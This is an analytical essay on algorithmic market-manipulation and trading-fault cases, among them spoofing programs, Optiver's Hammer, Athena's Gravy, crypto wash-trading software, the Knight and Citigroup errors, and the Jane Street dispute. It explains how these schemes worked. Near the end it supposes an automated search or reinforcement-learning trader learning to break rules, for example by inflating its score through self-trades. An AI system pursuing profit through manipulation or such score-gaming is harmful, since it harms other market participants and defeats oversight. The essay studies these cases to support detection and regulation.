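As part of that cooperation, Sarao testified against Jitesh Thakkar, whose company, Edge Financial Technologies, had built him another program. It had a "back-of-book" function that kept changing the size of Sarao's orders by one contract so that other people's orders would trade first. This worked because increasing an order's size usually sends it to the back of the queue at its price. If any part of one of these orders began to trade anyway, the program cancelled all of them, much as Coscia's program had.

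Prosecutors charged Thakkar in 2018 with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting spoofing. At his 2019 trial, the judge acquitted him of conspiracy for lack of evidence that he and Sarao had agreed to break the law. The jury could not reach a verdict on the other charges, and the government dropped them.

Sarao specified the behaviour and had it coded, so the violation was designed whatever Thakkar knew. Thakkar's own guilt depended on whether he understood what the program was for and meant to help. The prosecution's best argument was the function itself, because it is hard to think of many honest reasons for a trader to keep giving up a place in the queue and then withdraw the order at the first trade. But orders are spoofs only if somebody places them intending to cancel, and a programmer may not know what else the client is doing. The same program could sit unused or serve a strategy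 the programmer never sees.

Park, by contrast, had heard the purpose of the program as well as its technical requirements, because Coscia had used the word "decoy" with him. Prosecutors called him as a witness and did not try him with Coscia. The two cases suggest that a programmer faces the most legal risk when a client explains why a feature is needed. That gives clients and programmers a reason to keep their specifications purely technical, which would also make it harder to prove what the client intended.

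### Optiver's "Hammer"

Optiver's scheme relied on a contract called trading at settlement, or TAS. The buyer and seller of a TAS contract agree to trade a commodity future at that day's settlement price, plus or minus a fixed difference, before they know that price. The New York Mercantile Exchange calculated the settlement price from the volume-weighted average price of trades in a short closing period. A firm that had bought TAS contracts during the day could offset them by selling ordinary futures, and it made money if it sold those futures above the settlement price.

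Optiver planned to sell 20% to 30% of the futures just before the close and the rest during it, according to the CFTC's 2008 complaint. Suppose it had bought 1,000 TAS contracts in crude oil, each for 1,000 barrels. It sells 250 futures just before the close at $60.10 a barrel. It then sells 750 more during the closing period, which pushes the price down, and the settlement price is $60.00. Optiver sells those 750 at about $60.00 on average, so it makes little or nothing on them. But it earns $25,000 on the first 250, because it sold them at $60.10 and buys the matching oil at $60.00 through its TAS contracts. With the opposite TAS position, it could push the price up instead.

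According to a CFTC background paper on the case, Optiver's staff designed and refined the Hammer to get their orders to the front of the queue at each price. Every fast trading firm wants to be first in the queue, so the Hammer's code might have looked harmless to an investigator who read only that. The manipulation was in the plan to build up a large TAS position and then trade heavily in the opposite direction when the position's value was being set.

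Optiver's staff described this plan in emails and recorded calls. Christopher Dowson, one of the traders, said he wanted to "bully the market", according to the CFTC's announcement. The Sun Journal reported that Dowson and another defendant, Randal Meijer, called their activities "a fun game" and discussed moving on to sugar, wheat or corn. Dowson also said he was limiting the trades to keep them off CNBC, the business news channel, and called the cover story for the exchange a fairy tale.

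The CFTC alleged that the defendants tried to manipulate prices at least 19 times in March 2007 and succeeded at least five times. It alleged a profit of over $1 million, Courthouse News reported. In 2012 the defendants agreed to a court order requiring them to pay $14 million.

The Hammer case is a designed violation, but in a looser sense than Coscia's. People specified the forbidden effect and built software to help achieve it, but they still decided when to manipulate, so a reviewer looking only for manipulative rules in the code could have approved the Hammer.

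### Athena: from a lawful strategy to a manipulative one

Athena Capital Research, a small high-frequency trading firm in New York, also made money from closing prices, but it automated much more of the process. The SEC (2014) said the case was its first against a high-frequency trading firm for manipulation.

At the end of each day, the NASDAQ stock exchange holds an auction that sets each stock's closing price. Some investors commit in advance to buy or sell in this auction. If they want to buy more shares than others want to sell, there is an imbalance. Starting at 3:50 p.m. each day, ten minutes before the close, NASDAQ announced these imbalances. Athena responded with an order to fill the imbalance in the auction. It then traded in the opposite direction on the open market, hoping to finish the day with no shares. Athena called this second step "accumulation".

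This was a legitimate business. Investors who couldn't find enough sellers in the auction could buy from Athena, which took the risk that prices would move against it in the meantime. The trade magazine article *Athena price manipulation fine highlights risks of HFT* describes the underlying strategy as legal.

The profit depended on the difference between the closing price and what Athena paid for the shares it had accumulated. Suppose Athena has agreed to sell 10,000 shares in the auction. It buys 4,000 on the open market at $20.00. In the last two seconds it buys the remaining 6,000 quickly enough to drive the price up to $20.10, paying $20.05 on average. The 10,000 shares have cost an average of $20.03 per share. If the auction then closes at $20.10, Athena makes $700. If its last purchases had left the price at $20.00, it would have made nothing.

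In ordinary trading, market impact is a cost to a buyer, whose purchases push up the price it pays. Athena benefited from market impact because it also had an order to sell shares in the closing auction. Its program, called Gravy, bought shares in the last seconds of trading. This made the late purchases more expensive, but it also raised the closing price Athena received for every share it sold in the auction.

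The SEC's order quotes internal messages, and Zero Hedge's *HFT Firm Athena Engaged In Massive Closing Price Manipulation* reproduces many of them. In August 2008, staff compiled a spreadsheet showing how much an early version of Gravy had moved each stock's price. That month, an analyst reported that Gravy had made $5,300 on 33 stocks and listed the largest price moves. A manager on holiday replied that they now had some chips for Las Vegas.

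In early 2009 the same manager described how Athena wanted to accumulate stock. It would buy some at the start, buy more at an average price, and finish with "a crescendo at the end", according to the order quoted in Themis Trading's *Athena* (2014). In April, another manager examined a case in which Gravy had handled only about a quarter of the accumulation and had not moved the price. He wrote to his colleague and the chief technology officer that they should "make sure we always do our gravy with enough size".

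From June to December 2009, the period covered by the SEC's sanctions, Athena did nearly 60% of its accumulation in the last two seconds of trading. It accounted for more than 70% of NASDAQ trading in the affected stocks in the seconds before the close.

If the auction order failed to fill, larger late purchases would leave Athena with more shares bought at inflated prices, which its staff called being "stuck", according to the Fordham Journal of Corporate & Financial Law. Athena therefore added algorithms called Collars, which gave its auction orders priority over other firms'. More than 98% of these orders eventually filled at least partly. In a message quoted by Themis Trading, someone at Athena wrote that the firm could run "some aggressive gravy" when it was certain that its auction order would fill.

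### When did Athena's violation become designed?

Each of these changes made the strategy more profitable or reliable, so the violation may well have been selected at first. Staff may have tried a late burst of trading, seen that it made money, and increased it. The published extracts don't include the specification for the first version of Gravy, and Athena may have had an honest reason to trade late, since it had to get rid of its position before the close.

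The spreadsheet from August 2008 also doesn't settle whether anyone built Gravy to move prices, since honest trading firms measure their market impact too, to reduce it. The analyst's report is more suspicious, because it listed the biggest price moves alongside the profits and the manager celebrated. By then, Athena's staff knew that Gravy moved prices and seem to have been pleased. Under the four-question test, that is good evidence of knowledge but weaker evidence that anyone had built the program for that purpose.

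In the email of April 2009, by contrast, the manager had seen a trade without price impact and asked for larger trades in future. He was specifying the forbidden effect, or at least the size needed to produce it. In another message, someone at Athena complained of "extremely poor prices" after trading without a final burst, because the firm had supplied shares "with no price impact at all". This complaint also indicates that Athena wanted to move the price, since a firm trying to buy cheaply would have welcomed the lack of impact.

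The breach therefore counts as designed from April 2009 at the latest. The "crescendo" email may move that date a few months earlier, although a trader could want that pattern for other reasons. All of the trading that the SEC penalized came after April, so it all counts as designed, even if Gravy first emerged through selection.

The email probably changed little, since the profit motive was pushing the firm in the same direction anyway. If Athena had used an automated search to find the most profitable amount to buy in the last two seconds, the search would probably have increased the amount too. NASDAQ would have received much the same orders, and investors the same distorted closing prices. But nobody would have needed to write the April email, and the SEC would have lost some of its best evidence of intent. It might still have argued that Athena was severely reckless, particularly if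 anyone had looked at the spreadsheet.

Athena's staff also avoided pushing prices too far, partly because of the trading risk and partly because they feared regulators. After NASDAQ circulated a warning about suspicious orders near the close, the chief technology officer forwarded it with the words "Let's make sure we don't kill the golden goose." An automated search for profit would have limited its effect on prices in the same way only if its score included the chance of being caught.

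Athena settled with the SEC in October 2014 for a $1 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested its explanation of the messages. Themis Trading, a brokerage that often criticized high-frequency firms, called the penalty an insult and pointed out that in 2003 the SEC had fined another firm $450,000 for helping one customer mark the close in a single stock.

### Wash-trading software in cryptocurrency

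More recent designed cases come from cryptocurrency markets, where issuers need new tokens to look popular to attract buyers. In 2025 a federal court in Boston sentenced Aleksei Andriunin, founder of the market maker Gotbit, to eight months in prison, and the company agreed to forfeit about $23 million. Token issuers had paid Gotbit to create false trading volume, and its software traded between accounts that Gotbit controlled. Andriunin had openly described the service in a 2019 interview.

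CLS Global, a market maker based in the United Arab Emirates, pleaded guilty in a related case the same year. The FBI had created its own token and hired the company to trade it. An employee told the supposed client that CLS Global's algorithm bought and sold from many different wallets so that the trading would look natural. The company agreed to pay about $428,000.

These violations were almost certainly designed. A program trading with itself gains nothing from the trades and pays fees on them, so a search that counted only trading profits would normally reject the strategy. Clients paid Gotbit and CLS Global for false volume, and the firms had built their software to supply it.

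### Spoofing by hand

Many spoofing cases provide little evidence about algorithms, because people placed the orders themselves. For example, the CLS Blue Sky Blog describes the federal prosecution of Aleksandr Milrud alongside Sarao's. Milrud, a Canadian day trader, pleaded guilty to recruiting and coordinating overseas traders who placed and cancelled share orders.

In its case against Igor Oystacher and his firm, 3Red Trading, the CFTC alleged that Oystacher placed the orders manually, though their speed and number might suggest automation. According to the agency, from 2011 to 2016 he placed large orders near the best price, cancelled them within a second, and almost simultaneously traded in the other direction. The complaint listed at least 5,207 such orders in five futures markets.

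He could switch sides so quickly because of a feature in his trading software called "avoid orders that cross". It exists to stop a trader's own buy and sell orders from trading with each other, which could be a wash trade. If Oystacher had large buy orders waiting and entered a sell order at the same price, the software cancelled the buy orders first. The CFTC said this let him withdraw the misleading orders and trade against the people who had followed them within five milliseconds.

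In *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher et al* (2016), Judge St. Eve denied the CFTC's request to bar Oystacher from trading certain futures while the case continued, but she imposed restrictions on him and 3Red. Oystacher and 3Red settled that December for $2.5 million. The alleged plan was Oystacher's own, and it relied on a software feature that the designers had built for a lawful purpose.

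## Which violations came from faults and side effects?

In another group of cases, nobody at the firm wanted what happened, and the firm often lost a lot of money. In some of these cases, a program did something its programmers didn't intend. In others, the program worked as intended but received wrong inputs. Sometimes two programs each worked properly and lawfully, but together they did something that looked like a violation. Only this last mechanism has much in common with what an optimizer does.

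### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems, SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. In July 2012 Knight was updating SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August.

Knight intended the new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, according to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The firm had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each trading order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

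Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. The move left Power Peg without a way to detect that an order was complete and stop trading.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

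Starting at 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded this, but SMARS never received the information.

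Senior staff saw an enormous position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to any control that could block orders. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where this one came from. While they searched for the cause on the live system, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began running Power Peg too.

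Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short, or sold without owning, about $3.15 billion of others. In 37 stocks, Knight did more than half of the trading and the price moved by over 10%. The firm eventually lost more than $460 million.

Although this was a fault, Knight still broke rules unrelated to the bug. It had not marked its short sales as short or arranged to borrow the shares, as American law requires. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. That rule requires brokers to control the risks of the orders they send.

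### Latour's missing destinations

Latour Trading, a high-frequency firm, broke a rule that its programmers had written into its software. American shares trade on many exchanges, and an exchange generally may not execute an order at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere (a "trade-through"). Intermarket sweep orders are an exception. A trader who marks an order this way promises that they are simultaneously sending other orders to take all the better prices, so the exchange can execute it without checking.

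Suppose one exchange displays 100 shares for sale at $20.00 and another displays 500 at $20.01. A trader who wants 600 shares can send sweep orders to both. If only the order for 500 arrives, the trader buys 500 shares at $20.01, and the seller offering $20.00 sells nothing.

Latour was not a member of three smaller exchanges, so it sent its orders for them to the exchange operator BATS, with an instruction to pass them on. All its orders went through shared software maintained by its parent company, Tower Research. In June 2011, a Tower Research developer deleted some code that seemed inefficient while making a routine change for another trading team. Latour's routing instructions depended on that code, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Latour Trading LLC* (2015). From July, many of Latour's orders reached BATS with no further destination, and BATS executed or cancelled them itself.

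Latour's surveillance missed this for 15 months because it checked the orders as Latour's algorithms had written them, before the shared software translated them for the exchanges. BATS's reports showed where each trade had taken place, but Latour didn't check that field. About 9.3 million orders had broken the rules by October 2012, when FINRA asked about some of them. Latour then found the error and fixed it within hours.

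Latour sent roughly 3 million more improper orders because of a flaw in its own program's logic. Exchange data arrive with a slight delay, so a displayed price may no longer be available. From October 2010, if one of Latour's orders had traded at an exchange and the displayed price hadn't changed, the program assumed the data were late and didn't send another order there.

Sometimes the displayed price was still available. Latour's order might have traded with a hidden order at a better price, or the displayed order might have refilled automatically from a larger reserve. After one second, a failsafe was supposed to drop the assumption that the displayed price was gone. But the program checked the time only after it registered a new price, and in these cases it failed to register one.

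By August 2014, when Latour fixed the last of these problems, it had sent about 12.6 million improper orders and caused 1.1 million trade-throughs. It had earned $2.78 million in trading profits and exchange rebates from the orders, or about 22 cents per order. Latour gave up that money with interest and paid a $5 million penalty, according to the SEC's *Latour Trading Charged With Market Structure Rule Violations* (2015).

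The missing destinations look like a fault rather than a violation selected for profit, even though the orders made money. The developer deleted the code for an unrelated reason, and the SEC did not find that anyone at Latour knew about the error and kept it. The $2.78 million is everything Latour earned from the improper orders, so it doesn't show how much extra Latour earned by breaking the rule.

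The flawed assumption about late data is harder to classify. Latour introduced it deliberately, as part of an effort to avoid relying on orders that were unlikely to fill. Staff noticed part of the problem in September 2011 but did not fix it completely for almost three years. Still, their early adjustments greatly reduced the number of improper orders, which suggests they were trying to comply.

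### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

A program can also do damage when its code works but its data is wrong. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks ran a weekend test and forgot to stop using the test data afterward. On Monday morning, its system generated real quotes from the test data, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

Citigroup's error in London on 2 May 2022 was much larger. A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. This created an order for 58 million units of a share index priced at about $7,684 each. The resulting basket of 349 stocks was worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

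The trader checked a field that should have shown the true value. But the price feed for that field was down, so the system used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader, who had expected to see 58 million, continued.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's bank supervisor, counts 65 of these as hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The trader overrode the rest with one click. A last box valued the remaining orders at about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

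The remaining orders went to CitiSmart, Citigroup's system for algorithmic trading, which had controls of its own.

| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| CitiSmart rejected | 7 | $7 billion |
| CitiSmart suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control stopped | 42 | $24.6 billion |

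At 9:07, the trader noticed that a risk screen showed a large and growing bet against European shares, when it should have shown the opposite. The trader cancelled the basket at 9:10, about 14 minutes after sending it. CitiSmart's algorithm was spreading the sales over the whole day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares by then. An index of European shares outside Britain had meanwhile fallen to just over 4% below its previous close.

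The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not pass on any of the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While Citigroup was pushing the market down, the covering team was calling the bank's trading desks and reading the newswires to find out why the market was falling.

Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million. The equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error. London had no such block, though one would have stopped the whole order. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, Citigroup had also raised the price move that would suspend trading in a stock from 5% to 15%, and it didn't review the threshold until after the error.

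The Prudential Regulation Authority also criticized Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them. An earlier incident, in May 2018, illustrates the danger. A client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff split up the buy order and got two million shares into the closing auction with no price limit, but didn't see until afterwards that the exchange had rejected the sell order too. The purchase pushed up the closing price, the shares fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

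This might have looked to the exchange like marking the close. Athena profited from its late purchases because it had also agreed to sell shares at the closing price. But Citigroup's sell order never entered the auction, so the bank was left with two million shares it had bought at an inflated price.

### When a firm trades with itself

A firm can also produce something that looks like a wash trade without a bug or a wrong number. Suppose two teams at one firm have built separate programs that trade the same share. One makes markets and is offering 500 shares at $30.02. The other, which buys when it predicts a price rise, predicts one and buys those 500 shares, so the firm is both buyer and seller.

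The exchange reports a trade of 500 shares, but the firm owns as many shares as before and has lost only the fees. Both programs worked as designed, and neither had any information about whose order it was trading with. If this happens 60 times in a day, the firm adds 30,000 shares to the stock's reported volume. If the reported volume that day is 400,000 shares, that is 7.5% of it.

FINRA found cases in which self-trades exceeded 5% of a security's volume for the day, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Order Approving Proposed Rule Change* (2014). The share can be higher in a disturbed market. When the price of US government bonds swung sharply on 15 October 2014, self-trading made up 14.9% of cash trades in ten-year bonds at the start of the swing and 11.5% of trades in the related futures, according to Treasury & Risk's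 *Banks Called Out for Treasuries Volatility* (2015), which summarized an official inquiry.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-28* (2014) uses the term "self-trades" for unintentional trades between a firm's own orders. FINRA distinguishes these from wash sales, which are intended to create a false appearance of trading and are always illegal. If the orders come from unrelated algorithms, FINRA generally accepts the self-trades as genuine. If they come from a single algorithm or from related ones, the firm must have procedures to look for and prevent a pattern of self-trades, though an isolated one is not a problem. The current text of FINRA's *5210. Publication of Transactions and Quotations* keeps this approach.

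FINRA presumes that algorithms are related if they belong to the same smallest unit in a firm's system of internal controls, because the same people probably supervise them. A firm can rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that different people are in charge of the algorithms or that information barriers separate them. The two programs in the example would probably count as unrelated if their teams had separate managers and didn't share information.

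Sixty self-trades a day might still attract attention. FINRA has warned that frequent self-trades can suggest intent even when the algorithms are unrelated. The Futures Industry Association objected that volume alone is not evidence of intent, and preferred the approach of CME, the Chicago exchange, which accepts self-trades if independent traders placed the orders in good faith and without knowing about each other's orders. FINRA replied that its rule had a different purpose, which was to stop unintentional trades from giving the public a false picture of the market. According to the SEC, FINRA also refused to set a permitted number of self-trades because firms could then trade with themselves freely up to that number.

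### Faults in 2025 and 2026

Another firm overstated its trading volume without making any extra trades. Its order system automatically advertised its volume on Bloomberg, including orders that traders entered through an outside platform. If a trader changed one of those orders by hand, the system counted both the original and the new version, according to FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions August 2025* (2025). The firm had no procedure for checking whether its advertisements were accurate.

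Faulty cryptocurrency trading programs have mostly hurt their owners. In June 2026, a bug caused a trading bot to send 167 Ether, worth nearly $300,000, to a random wallet (IBTimes UK, *Ethereum Trading Bot Error Sends $300k to Wrong Wallet*, 2026). Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes an AI trading bot that sent $250,000 instead of a small tip.

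Large banks still have similar problems. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCA told wholesale banks to strengthen their controls on algorithmic trading, among other things, after it found failures that had led to unintended positions and gaps in monitoring.

### Which of these cases bear on optimizers?

Knight's eighth server would have sent the same orders whatever Knight was trying to maximize. No optimization process had found that behaviour, and one searching for profit would have rejected it. Citigroup's typing error could have happened just as easily at an organization that wasn't seeking profit. Both cases are good evidence about how firms control their programs and how much damage a program can do before anyone stops it, but they are not evidence that a program rewarded for profit will learn to break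 rules.

Self-trading is closer to what learning systems do, because the rule concerns the combined effect of two programs, while each program's objective covers only its own trades. A reviewer could examine each program separately and find nothing wrong. But a self-trade by itself is still only a side effect. Two of a firm's programs with fixed rules can trade with each other by chance, and the firm pays fees each time.

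That changes if the firm scores the programs separately and lets one of them adapt. Suppose the market maker in the example bought its 500 shares at $30.00. Selling them to the other program at $30.02 adds $10 to its score, though the firm as a whole gains nothing. If an automated search adjusts the market maker's prices to raise that score, it may settle on prices at which the other program reliably buys. The self-trades then multiply because they raise the score, which makes the violation a selected one. If a reinforcement-learning program adjusted the prices instead, the violation would be learned.

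An investigator could test this more easily than most suspected violations because the firm controls both sides of the trade. The firm could switch off the buying program, repeat the search, and see whether the market maker still settled on the same prices. Scoring both programs on the firm's total profit would remove the incentive in this example, since self-trades only cost the firm fees. That change might not be enough if the false volume attracted other traders whose business made the firm money.

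Profit can affect how long even a bug survives. Knight's staff began looking for the cause almost at once, as enormous positions built up. Latour's missing destinations caused no obvious loss and lasted until a regulator asked about them. A firm that investigates only when it loses money will tend to keep the bugs that cost it nothing, including some that harm other traders. Two cases can't establish this, and Latour's error was also harder to spot, because improper orders were only about 2% of its sweep orders. But FINRA gave a similar reason for its rule on self-trades. It believed firms would otherwise let the trades continue, because preventing them cost money.

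## What happens when a profitable strategy meets a rule whose reach is disputed?

Some firms defend a trading strategy that worked as they intended. They agree that they placed the orders and made the money, but dispute that any rule forbade it. These cases come closest to selected violations, because the traders were looking for profit and the objection came afterwards. The cases are also hard to count as violations, because courts have cleared some of the traders and have not yet ruled on others.

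### Two Norwegians and a predictable program

Timber Hill, a market maker owned by the American broker Interactive Brokers, ran a program that quoted prices for thinly traded shares on the Oslo stock exchange. After each trade, the program moved its prices by an amount that didn't depend on how many shares had been traded. Two day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, noticed this.

Suppose the program offers to buy a share at 10.00 kroner and sell it at 10.10, and raises both prices by 0.05 whenever someone buys. A trader buys 5,000 shares at 10.10. He then buys 100 shares four times, at 10.15, 10.20, 10.25 and 10.30. He has spent 54,590 kroner on 5,400 shares, and the program now offers to buy at 10.25. He sells everything for 55,350 and makes 760 kroner. Without the four small purchases, he would have had to sell his 5,000 shares at 10.05, for a loss of 250.

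In 2010 a court in Oslo convicted both men of market manipulation and gave them suspended prison sentences. Prosecutors argued that the small purchases served only to move the price. The defence replied that every trade was real, that anyone could have made it, and that Timber Hill had chosen how its program would respond. The defence eventually won, and Norway's Supreme Court made the acquittals final in May 2012.

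No program broke a rule here, because people found the trick and used it against Timber Hill's program. But a learning algorithm trading against that program could have found the same trick by trial and error, since the program responded so predictably. The acquittals make it harder to say that such an algorithm would have learned a violation.

### DRW's unaccepted bids

The CFTC lost a similar argument in the United States. In 2010 DRW, a Chicago trading firm founded by Don Wilson, built a large position in a new futures contract based on interest-rate swaps. In a swap, one side pays a fixed interest rate and the other pays a rate that varies with the market. DRW was in the position of the fixed payer, who gains when rates rise.

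Each day, the side of the new contract that had lost money paid the other in cash. The only difference from an ordinary swap was that the recipient owed no interest on that cash. For example, suppose that when rates rise, DRW receives $1 million and can lend it at 4%, earning $40,000 over a year. When rates fall, it must pay $1 million but can borrow it at 2%, paying $20,000 in interest over a year. This advantage made the new contract worth more to the fixed payer than an ordinary swap, but the clearing house generally set the new contract's daily settlement price from the rates on ordinary swaps.

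The clearing house's method also considered electronic bids in the last 15 minutes before settlement. From January to August 2011, DRW placed more than 1,000 bids in that window, at rates above those for ordinary swaps. Nobody accepted any of them. The settlement price rose, and so did the daily payments to DRW. The CFTC sued DRW and Wilson in 2013, alleging a gain of at least $20 million.

After a trial without a jury, Judge Richard Sullivan ruled for DRW and Wilson in November 2018. The CFTC had to prove that they had intentionally caused an artificial price, but it had not shown that the price was artificial. Anyone could have accepted the bids, and DRW would have been glad to trade at those rates because it thought the contract was worth more. Sullivan wrote that it "is not illegal to be smarter than your counterparties in a swap transaction," and he rejected as circular the CFTC's theory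 that a price was artificial simply because DRW had meant to influence it.

Like Athena with its late purchases, DRW wanted its bids to move a price on which a larger position depended. But DRW had a reason to want its bids accepted even if they did not affect the price, whereas Athena's staff complained when their purchases did not move it. A useful test is therefore whether the trader would still have wanted the trade if it had no effect on the price.

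### Jane Street's options trades in India

The largest dispute of this kind began with a lawsuit over a trade secret. In April 2024 the press reported that Jane Street, an American trading firm, had accused the hedge fund Millennium of using its secret strategy. A hearing revealed that the strategy involved Indian options, and press coverage said it had made $1 billion in 2023. SEBI, the Indian regulator, read the reports and began to examine Jane Street's trades.

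SEBI issued an interim order against Jane Street on 3 July 2025, without first hearing the firm's side. The National Stock Exchange of India published the full text in *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). The order mostly concerns Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank stocks. Call options on the index gain value when it rises, and put options gain value when it falls. On the day the options expire, their payout depends on the index's closing level.

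The options market was much larger than the market for the underlying stocks. SEBI measured each option by its cash equivalent, the amount of the index that would gain or lose as much as the option when the index moved slightly. By this measure, trading in Bank Nifty options on 17 January 2024 was 353 times trading in the index's 12 stocks. A firm could therefore move the index by trading the stocks and profit from the movement through options.

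That day was an expiry day and the most profitable in SEBI's sample. The index had opened more than 3% down after HDFC Bank's results apparently disappointed investors. SEBI divided Jane Street's trading into two periods.

| 17 January 2024 | Bank stocks and futures | Bank Nifty options |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 to 11:47 | Bought 43.7 billion rupees' worth | Added bets on a fall equivalent to selling 321 billion rupees of the index |
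| 11:49 to 15:30 | Sold 53.7 billion rupees' worth | Closed some bets and let others expire |
| Result | Lost 0.6 billion rupees | Made 7.3 billion rupees |

According to SEBI, the morning purchases held up the index, which made calls expensive and puts cheap. Jane Street sold the calls and bought the puts. Its afternoon sales then pushed the index down, which benefited both positions. The scheme lost money on the stocks and futures, but the loss was small compared with the possible gain, since each 1% fall in the index would have earned roughly 3.2 billion rupees on options bets of 321 billion.

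SEBI alleged the same pattern on 14 other days, and alleged that Jane Street had marked the close on six more. On 10 July 2024, for example, the firm sold about 28 billion rupees of stocks and futures in the last hour while holding options equivalent to a 442 billion rupee bet on a fall. SEBI barred four Jane Street companies from the market and impounded 48.4 billion rupees, which Business Recorder reported as $567 million. That was the firm's entire options profit on the 21 days, without deducting losses on stocks and futures.

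### Arbitrage or manipulation?

Tiwari and Modak report in *Jane Street calls Sebi order 'fundamentally mistaken' over allegations* that Jane Street told its staff the trades were "basic index arbitrage" and Sebi's order was "fundamentally mistaken". Arbitrage means buying something in one market and selling its equivalent at a higher price in another. Business Standard (2025) said the core question of the case was whether the trades were legal arbitrage or market abuse.

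Suppose the shares in an index cost 47,000 rupees, but people hoping for a recovery have bid up the calls until the options imply a price of 47,100. An arbitrageur buys the shares and sells the index through options, by selling calls and buying puts. The options expire that afternoon and will then no longer protect against a fall in the shares, so the arbitrageur has to sell the shares too. The arbitrageur has bought shares in the morning and sold them before the close, just as Jane Street did. Jane Street's loss on the stocks and futures, to which SEBI gave great weight, also proves little by itself, because an arbitrageur can lose on one side of the trade and make more on the other.

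The amounts are harder to explain as simple arbitrage, in which the two sides are about equal, because Jane Street's new options bets were 7.3 times its purchases of stocks and futures. Roughly 277 billion rupees of the options bets had no matching purchase and amounted to a bet that the index would fall. In 2024 the firm had told SEBI that its trades in stocks and futures were meant to "remove unwanted delta", or reduce its exposure to movements in the index. Buying stocks does reduce the risk of a bet on a fall, but these purchases offset only a small part of that risk.

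It is lawful to bet that an index will fall and to hedge part of that bet, so SEBI also needs to show that Jane Street's purchases moved the index and that Jane Street made them for that purpose. Much of SEBI's evidence on price impact is weak. It compared the price of each trade with that of the trade before and added up the differences. By this method, Jane Street's purchases raised ICICI Bank's share price by 1,653 rupees in the morning, and everyone else's trades lowered it by 1,659. The share cost less than 1,010 rupees all morning and ended the period 6.45 rupees lower.

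Figures like these can arise without any lasting effect on the price. Suppose the best bid is 990.00 and the best ask is 990.05. Jane Street buys at 990.05, someone else sells at 990.00, and this happens 1,000 times. Under SEBI's method, Jane Street has raised the price by 50 rupees and the others have lowered it by 50, though overall the price has not moved. The method does show that Jane Street was buying aggressively, because a patient buyer would have bid 990.00 and waited.

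The first eight minutes of trading are better evidence for SEBI. The index rose by about 600 points while Jane Street bought 5.7 billion rupees' worth of the six largest stocks and their futures. It also used options to bet the equivalent of 87.5 billion rupees, more than 15 times as much, on a fall in the index. Some of the rise may have been an ordinary recovery after a sharp fall. The index gained 240 points in the first minute alone, and by SEBI's own figures, other traders accounted for nearly all of HDFC Bank's rise in that minute.

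Jane Street's lawyer, Darius Khambata, told the tribunal that the stocks in the index had risen while the firm was selling them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). This is a fair objection to the claim that the firm controlled the index, but the selling could still have had a smaller effect, since the stocks might have risen further without it.

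SEBI's choice of days is another limitation. It started with Jane Street's 30 most profitable days in Bank Nifty options and looked for suspicious patterns among them. SEBI said it used profit only to choose a sample, not as evidence of illegality. But a sample chosen this way can't show how often the same pattern lost money, which would help distinguish a reliable scheme from a risky bet. The 18 days it chose from January 2023 to March 2025 produced options profits of 44.7 billion rupees, while the firm's total profit in India over that period was about 365 billion rupees, which Fortune (2025) puts at $4.3 billion.

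### Who or what chose the pattern?

If SEBI is right, the violation was probably designed. In its order, SEBI says that Jane Street's trading systems were "clearly designed" to reverse the morning's purchases by the end of the day. It inferred this from how the pattern repeated on 15 days. But a search for profit would also produce repetition. Jane Street's staff could have started with ordinary arbitrage, found that they made more when the options side was larger, and kept increasing it without asking why. The violation would then be selected, much like Athena's in its early months.

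Specifications, internal messages and records of parameter searches could settle this. So could a minute-by-minute calculation of whether options were expensive enough to justify each stock purchase at the price Jane Street paid. If they were, the firm had a reason to buy the stocks regardless of any effect on the index.

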